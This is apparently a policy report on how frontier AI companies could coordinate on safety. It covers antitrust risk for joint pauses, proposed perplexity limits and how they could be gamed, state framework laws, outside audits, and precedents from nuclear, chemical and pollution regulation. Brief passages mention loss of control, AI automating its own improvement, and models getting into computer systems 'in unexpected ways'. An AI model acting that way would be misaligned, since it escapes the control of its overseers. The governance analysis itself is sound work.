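Suppose the nine had instead agreed that none of them would apply before January 2021. They could have given the same reason, public safety, but the agreement would have held back a company that already had good evidence. If its vaccine worked, people would also have died because of the delay. An agreement about how much evidence a product needs is therefore easier to defend than one about when it may go on sale.

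The pledge probably didn't change the trials much, since the FDA could already reject a weak application. Its main value was reassurance, and it gave the companies a public reason to resist political pressure. It had no penalties, but it had little need for them because regulators would see the trial data.

### Why a joint pause could be illegal

An agreement to pause AI development looks more like the imaginary January deadline than the real pledge. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements. But they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it, and a court could treat a joint pause as that kind of agreement.

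Safety might not be an acceptable defence even if a court did consider the reasons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the purpose of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on strangers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

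Two researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, have proposed a scheme in which a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities triggers a pause at its own developer and at others working on similar models. Work resumes once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead argues that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low, but the others may carry on.
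- If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
- If they sign a formal agreement with one another, the risk is highest.

The difficulty is that commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause trustworthy, and also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

There are good reasons to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit claimed to be worried about toxic fumes from plastic conduit, and packed a meeting of an American fire-safety association with 230 recruits to vote against a proposal to approve it. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies.

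The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

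The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors offer a useful model. Under them, a voluntary standard on environmental or social goals is unlikely to raise concerns if, among other conditions, any interested competitor can take part, members share only the sensitive information they need to, and each remains free to adopt a higher standard. The German carmakers' arrangement would have failed the last condition.

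### The request for an exemption

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

AI users then sued the companies over the alleged slowdown, basing their case on this sequence. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. If this approach succeeds, other companies may say less in public, which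 would make it harder to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

Congress hadn't passed an antitrust exemption when the users sued. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. "Moat-digging" means building barriers to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

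Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to limit development themselves. The two requests can be consistent, though, because a company might prefer a law and want to coordinate until Congress passes one. The law would matter more, because an exemption would only permit companies to agree, and, as Felstead points out, companies that obey a legal requirement to stop aren't conspiring with one another.

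### Amodei's plan and OpenAI's limits

In November, Amodei followed his September call for coordination by outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader controls on the pace of development. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

OpenAI's proposals rely more on a shared measurement. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half would score 2. Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their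 models well enough.

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These must be values of the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, because perplexity can't be below 1.

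A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that every company should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind, which is the risk of being the only careful player in an assurance game. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

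Altman has also said that no company should let its safety depend on what its competitors do. That is hard to reconcile with the marginal risk section of OpenAI's framework, which lets the company weaken safeguards because of a competitor's release. OpenAI could remove that section without anyone else's agreement.

### Is perplexity the right thing to limit?

Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, so it doesn't capture what a model learns later through reinforcement learning.

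A limit on pretraining loss can miss large differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Any limit on loss that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3. Lorica adds that, in Anthropic's view, a limit would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or to spend the time finding better training methods.

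Companies could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear further below a limit than it really was. They still think a simple perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development. Pachocki had himself acknowledged several weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing figures from different companies.

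Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking three other things: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These cover more of the process than pretraining loss does, but they can't be calculated from a finished model. Outsiders need the company's records, or an evaluator who can see those records.

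### Should companies set their own pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to defer to the company, or to end up working for it.

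Anthropic's first embedded evaluation supports part of this criticism. METR's evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers know they are trusting METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see. A government inspector could have checked the same evidence without publishing it.

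Whether a limit benefits the leading company depends on its design. Suppose Larch is six months ahead of its nearest competitor. If a rule slows both companies equally, Larch stays ahead. If a rule stops everyone at the same level of capability, Larch reaches it first and has to wait while the competitor catches up. Requirements for audits and evaluators can also put a small company at a disadvantage, because it may struggle to pay for them. The accusation that leading companies use safety standards to protect their position is therefore more plausible for an equal slowdown or an expensive audit than for a common ceiling on capability. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That commercial interest is a reason for someone other than the leaders to choose the design.

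Karpf's objection is much weaker against Amodei's request for a law than against a private agreement, because legislators can reject the parts that mainly help Anthropic. Legislators will still need the companies' knowledge. Without Pachocki's and Kaplan's figures, outsiders would find it much harder to judge whether a perplexity limit makes sense.

### Five questions for any joint standard

The carmakers and vaccine makers suggest five questions to ask about any safety agreement between competitors:

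1. Does it raise or lower care? The vaccine makers set a minimum, but the German carmakers set a maximum.
2. Is it public? Customers couldn't object to an agreement on AdBlue that they had never heard of.
3. Can outsiders check it? Regulators could compare the vaccine makers' promise with their trial data.
4. May members do more? A vaccine maker could run a longer trial, but a German carmaker that cleaned its exhaust better would have broken the agreement.
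5. Does anyone outside oversee it? The FDA could refuse a vaccine, whereas California had to find other suppliers before the carmakers moved.

| Agreement or proposal | Effect on care | Public? | Can outsiders check it? | May members do more? | Outside oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US carmakers, as alleged | Lowers it | Only the research programme | No | No | None over the alleged delay |
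| German carmakers | Lowers it | No | No | No | None until Daimler reported it |
| Vaccine makers | Raises it slightly | Yes | Yes, through regulators | Yes | Medicines regulators |
| Amodei's proposed law | Raises it, if the limits are strict | Yes | Partly, through evaluators and audits | Yes | Government, if it becomes law |
| OpenAI's common limits | Depends on where they are | Yes | Partly, but companies can manipulate the score | Yes | None named |
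| Pachocki's and Kaplan's published figures | None directly | Yes | Not without company records | Yes | None yet |

The most important question is whether an agreement makes companies more or less careful. If the German carmakers had announced their agreement and hired an auditor to enforce it, the agreement would only have been more effective at keeping exhaust dirty. The other questions help outsiders check companies' claims that an agreement makes them more careful.

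OpenAI's common limits could do well on all five if an outside body set the thresholds, tested the finished models as well as their pretraining, and could penalise companies that broke the rules. The limits might still violate American competition law. Although members could be as careful as they liked, the limits would restrict how soon they could release more capable models, and courts traditionally treat that kind of restriction as harmful. A law setting the same limits would largely remove this problem and would also bind companies that refused to join.

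## What stops common practice from getting weaker?

A standard that follows what companies already do will fall when they do less. Governments and industries have tried to prevent this by basing standards on the best companies instead of average ones, by penalising or embarrassing those that fall behind, and by making companies answer to a law or an outside auditor. Some of these methods have worked well, and at least one seems to have made pollution worse.

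### Standards based on the best performers

The US Clean Air Act uses the cleanest plants in an industry to set the minimum standard for the rest. Since 1990 it has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic air pollution from each type of plant, such as cement works. If a type has at least 30 existing plants, the limit for them must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12% of those the EPA has data on. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant.

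Suppose that 50 plants emit an average of 20 grams of mercury for every tonne they produce. The cleanest 12 percent are six plants. If those six emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams per tonne, the limit is their average, 4 grams. Every plant above the limit, including two of those six, usually has up to three years to get down to it.

Under this rule, the owner of a plant that emits 20 grams gains nothing by pointing out that competitors emit the same amount. If the dirtiest plants get dirtier, the limit doesn't change, because the calculation excludes them. The EPA may consider cost only when deciding whether to set a limit stricter than the legal minimum. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit threw out the agency's limits for brick kilns because the EPA hadn't properly based them on what the best kilns achieved.

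The EPA set limits of this kind for coal and oil power plants in 2012. By 2017 these plants emitted 86% less mercury than in 2010, according to the agency. But cheap natural gas pushed many coal plants out of business in those years, and several states had their own mercury rules, so the federal limits probably caused only part of the fall. The limits don't tighten automatically. The EPA must review them every eight years, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2013 that the agency doesn't have to recalculate the minimum in these reviews.

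Japan's Top Runner programme applies a similar idea to products such as air conditioners and cars. Since 1999, officials have started from the most efficient model on sale, considered how much the technology could improve, and set a target for several years later. Each manufacturer's products must meet the target on average, weighted by sales, so a company can keep selling an inefficient model if it sells enough efficient ones. Japan's economy ministry compared the gains it had expected with those it measured:

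| Product | Period | Expected gain in efficiency | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Computers | 1997–2005 | 83.0% | 99.1% |

Manufacturers beat all of these targets, but the figures don't show how much their products would have improved without them. Computers, for example, were becoming more efficient all over the world. A company that has to meet a target may also improve its test results more than its product, which makes the refrigerator figure less reliable. In 2006 Japan changed its official test because refrigerators used much more electricity in people's homes than the old test suggested.

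Both programmes depend on measurements that officials can compare, and grams of mercury are much easier to compare than safeguards against loss of control. They also need enough companies. For types with fewer than 30 plants, the Clean Air Act bases the minimum on the average of the best five. If Larch and its four competitors test for 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 weeks, the best five would be the whole industry, and the minimum would be its average of 10 weeks. A rule for so few companies would have to use the best one or two. If it used only the best, the minimum would be 16 weeks, but one company would decide how much testing everyone had to do. The others would also have a strong reason to persuade that company not to get too far ahead, as the German carmakers persuaded each other.

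The rule might be easier to apply to the contents of safety frameworks, since Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that most companies could improve theirs greatly by borrowing from the best. A regulator could require every framework to include what the best ones include. It would still have to check that companies followed their frameworks.

### Self-regulation, with and without penalties

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

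Teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, and INPO then grades it from 1 to 5. The chief executives see the grades, which aren't public, and learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

The threat of government action makes INPO harder to ignore. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the management of the company that owned the plant, and the company's two top executives soon left.

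In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in a year of operation. Twenty years later it usually had none. Over the same period, reactors went from producing 56% of their maximum output to 88%. INPO probably contributed, but every American operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident, and from the 1990s many owners could make more money by running their plants more reliably.

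The chemical industry offers a better comparison because many companies stayed out of its programme. Responsible Care began in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and other dangers, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they did, and they faced no real penalty for falling short.

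*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared releases of toxic chemicals from more than 3,000 American plants between 1987 and 1996. Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, already polluted more than similar companies, and they then improved more slowly than those that stayed out.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found a larger problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for the possibility that companies with more to hide were keener to join. Between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's pollution by an average of 15.9%, compared with similar plants whose owners hadn't joined. Plants in the study were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so members lost the equivalent of almost four years' progress. One possible reason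 is that membership protected a company's reputation whether or not it cut its pollution.

Yet *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by about 69%. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. That could explain why the same programme, with the same weak enforcement, affected accidents and emissions so differently. If it does, voluntary codes among AI companies should do more to prevent the theft of model weights than to stop strangers from using a model to make a weapon.

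When INPO began, nuclear companies had advantages that AI companies lack. Most sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by telling one another what had gone wrong. They also had a regulator that could close a plant. AI companies compete for the same customers, and their main safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, doesn't appear to inspect or penalise its members. Penalties needn't come from a government, though. Medical journals got drug companies to register their trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. Insurers or large customers could similarly refuse to deal with an AI company that failed an inspection.

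### Public rankings

A ranking gives a company a reason to improve even if nobody can fine it. The Good Pharma Scorecard rates drug companies on how openly they share clinical trial information. Jennifer Miller, Joseph Ross and colleagues rated 12 companies for *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices among large pharmaceutical companies* (2019), showed them their scores on sharing data, and gave them 30 days to improve before publication.

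At first, three of the companies fully met the standard, and the median score was 63%. After the 30 days, four met it and the median had risen to 80%. That is a big change after just a letter, but there was no comparison group, and a company could raise its score by improving its data-sharing policy before it shared any more data.

Who sees the results also matters. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared Wisconsin hospitals whose performance results were published with others that received their results privately or not at all. Hospitals in the public report did more to improve than those that received a private report. The researchers hadn't chosen the public group at random, so its hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that managers responded to publicity as well as to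 information.

Several rankings already cover AI companies, but disclosure still appears to have declined. A ranking can even give companies an excuse, because a company with a poor score can still boast that it came third. Rankings should therefore grade each company against a fixed standard. They should also praise the leaders, who might otherwise relax when they see how far ahead they are, as the frugal households in San Marcos did.

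### Laws that require a safety framework

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Commission's code of practice all turn a habit of the leading AI companies into a duty. In SB 53, California's legislators described publishing a framework as "an industry best practice" but added that some developers weren't reporting enough (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework and follow it. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards and security. However, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* only requires a company to describe "how" it approaches each one, so Larch could comply by accurately describing a weak approach.

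New York's law is similar. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new state office will be able to write further rules. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the act also requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

| Rule | Can a company weaken its framework? | Must it give reasons? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
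| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Yes, publicly, within 30 days of a material change | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | Yes, publicly, within 30 days of a material change | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Code of practice (EU) | Yes, if the framework remains state of the art and the risks remain acceptable | Yes, in a changelog that goes to the EU's AI Office | The AI Act allows fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

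*Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, from Cybersecurity Law Report, describes the amendment that set New York's 30-day limit. Neither state requires a company to ask permission before weakening its framework or defines what counts as a good reason for doing so. A company could apparently justify the change by saying that its competitors test for only 10 days.

Even so, Larch would have to put that reason in writing. SB 53 also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. So if Larch cited its competitors' practice as the reason, it would need some basis for believing that they test for 10 days.

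The European code sets a higher standard than SB 53. The code calls for a state-of-the-art framework, while SB 53 mentions "industry-consensus best practices", which would get weaker if the whole industry relaxed. But a company that doesn't sign the code can try to show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

The American penalties are small. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2025) lists a limit of $1 million for SB 53, which Anthropic took in about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft of the bill allowed $10 million. New York made similar cuts to its penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A European fine could be far larger. A company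 with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined 3% of it, or $300 million.

No regulator appears to have fined an AI company under any of these rules yet, so the best evidence is how companies prepared for them. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher calls it much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk without promising particular safeguards at each one. She argues that the law therefore enforces the vague document but not the detailed one. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

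OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 when it announced its Frontier Governance Framework. It said the new document covers specific legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

Splitting the documents may not protect the companies completely. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as written protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That definition also fits the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework, so a court might treat them as frameworks even if the companies label them differently. The ban on misleading statements also applies beyond the compliance document.

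Having two documents is also defensible. A company that could be fined for missing any promise might promise very little, and a separate voluntary policy lets it aim higher. But the public then has to know which promises the law enforces, and someone who reads only the more ambitious document could easily get this wrong.

Critics' deeper objection is that the companies still write the rules they have to follow. A company with a duty to follow its own framework mainly risks a penalty for breaking a promise that is still in force. Larch can avoid the penalty by deleting the promise first, just as the social media platforms deleted many of theirs before the EU's disinformation code became subject to audits.

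Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who has worked in the White House, sees SB 53's flexibility as arguably a strength. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best safety practices, so technologists should lead. He has a point, because a law passed in 2023 might have required tests that are useless for today's AI agents, and companies would have spent money on them that could have gone to better tests. Flexibility also lets a company that finds a better safeguard adopt it without waiting for the law to change.

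His argument supports keeping technical detail out of a statute, but it doesn't justify letting each company choose its own minimum. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the rules for American public companies and a federal agency oversees it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version for AI in which the government would decide the results it wanted and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Those bodies would need close supervision, because AI companies might otherwise pick the most lenient one, as banks did with rating agencies.

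Industry practice also affects which laws legislators can pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and foreign rules, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. These laws can make a company adopt a framework, but they rarely require more than the leading companies were already doing. A court, by contrast, can decide after an accident that the whole industry was careless.

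### Outside audits

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised in the White House Accord to let outsiders check their safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

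The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 each company must have minimum internal standards for these controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

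Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the labs' promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor in December and still have no audit a year later. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own standards.

The accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, how independent auditors must be, or what to do about conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One auditor might examine everything, while another might examine only a few controls it had helped design. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap.

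In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others proposed a way to fill part of this gap. The paper covers evaluators who work inside AI companies, but most of its conditions would suit any auditor. Under these conditions, AI companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds.

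An experiment in India shows how much difference an auditor's independence can make. The state of Gujarat required factories to have their pollution audited, but the factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this system for about half of the 473 factories they studied. They assigned each of those factories an auditor at random, paid the auditor from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

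Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were well above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The factories also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. Because the researchers chose the factories at random, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the figures on American power plants or Japanese refrigerators.

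Under the White House Accord, each AI company will hire its own auditor, much as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The government could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that all the companies contribute to. Companies might reasonably worry about letting strangers see valuable secrets, but the government could screen the auditors and let a company object to one that also worked for a competitor.

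Even a fully independent auditor can't fix a weak standard. Gujarat had a legal limit, so an auditor could measure a factory's smoke and report whether it exceeded that limit. But if Larch's framework requires 10 days of testing, an auditor can confirm only that Larch tested for 10 days, not that 10 days is enough. The audit might even make people less likely to question the standard, because they could mistake compliance for safety. Gallagher makes the same point about Anthropic, which would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework because it designed that document to be easy to meet.

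Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then learn which safeguards work, and scientists could judge how well the investigators had done their job.

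This objection is strongest for loss of control. An auditor can already check whether a company published a system card on time, how many days it spent on a test, and who has access to its model weights. These are also the kinds of promises a company can most easily weaken without outsiders noticing. Cotra's investigations could meanwhile help develop standards for the harder questions. Those standards would have to keep up with the technology, because Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

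States have slowly begun to legislate on audits. CSIS reports that legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they became law, although a bill that Illinois approved in 2026 includes it. In September California passed two laws about auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a system for recognising independent bodies that can assess AI models. From 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the AI audits that companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, but a software trade association opposed them because it feared California would create its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

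### Which mechanisms are most promising for AI?

This ranking gives most weight to the evidence that a mechanism works, and then considers how well it would suit AI companies.

| Rank | Mechanism | Evidence that it works | Fit to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audits by auditors the company doesn't choose or pay directly | Strong: a randomised experiment | Good for testing, disclosure and security; poor for loss of control until there are better measurements |
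| 2 | Standards based on the best performers | Moderate: large gains, but other causes contributed | Moderate: few companies, and safety is hard to measure |
| 3 | Self-regulation with inspections and penalties | Moderate: one impressive case with no comparison group | Moderate: needs a serious outside threat, and AI companies are direct competitors |
| 4 | Laws that require a safety framework | Too new to judge | Good, but companies still write most of the content |
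| 5 | Public rankings | Weak: small studies and short-term changes | Good: cheap and already in use, but easy to ignore |
| 6 | Self-regulation without penalties | Bad for pollution, good for accidents | Poor for harm to strangers |

The second and third options could easily swap places in this ranking. After a serious AI accident, companies might feel as dependent on each other as nuclear operators did in 1979, which would make an institute like INPO much more realistic. Until then, a best-performer rule has the advantage of not requiring competitors to trust one another.

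Laws about safety frameworks rank only fourth because nobody knows yet whether they work, but the first two mechanisms would probably depend on such laws. An AI company is unlikely to give up choosing its own auditor, or to accept its most careful competitor's standard as its minimum, unless a law requires it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require either, though they make companies publish documents that an auditor could check and a regulator could compare.
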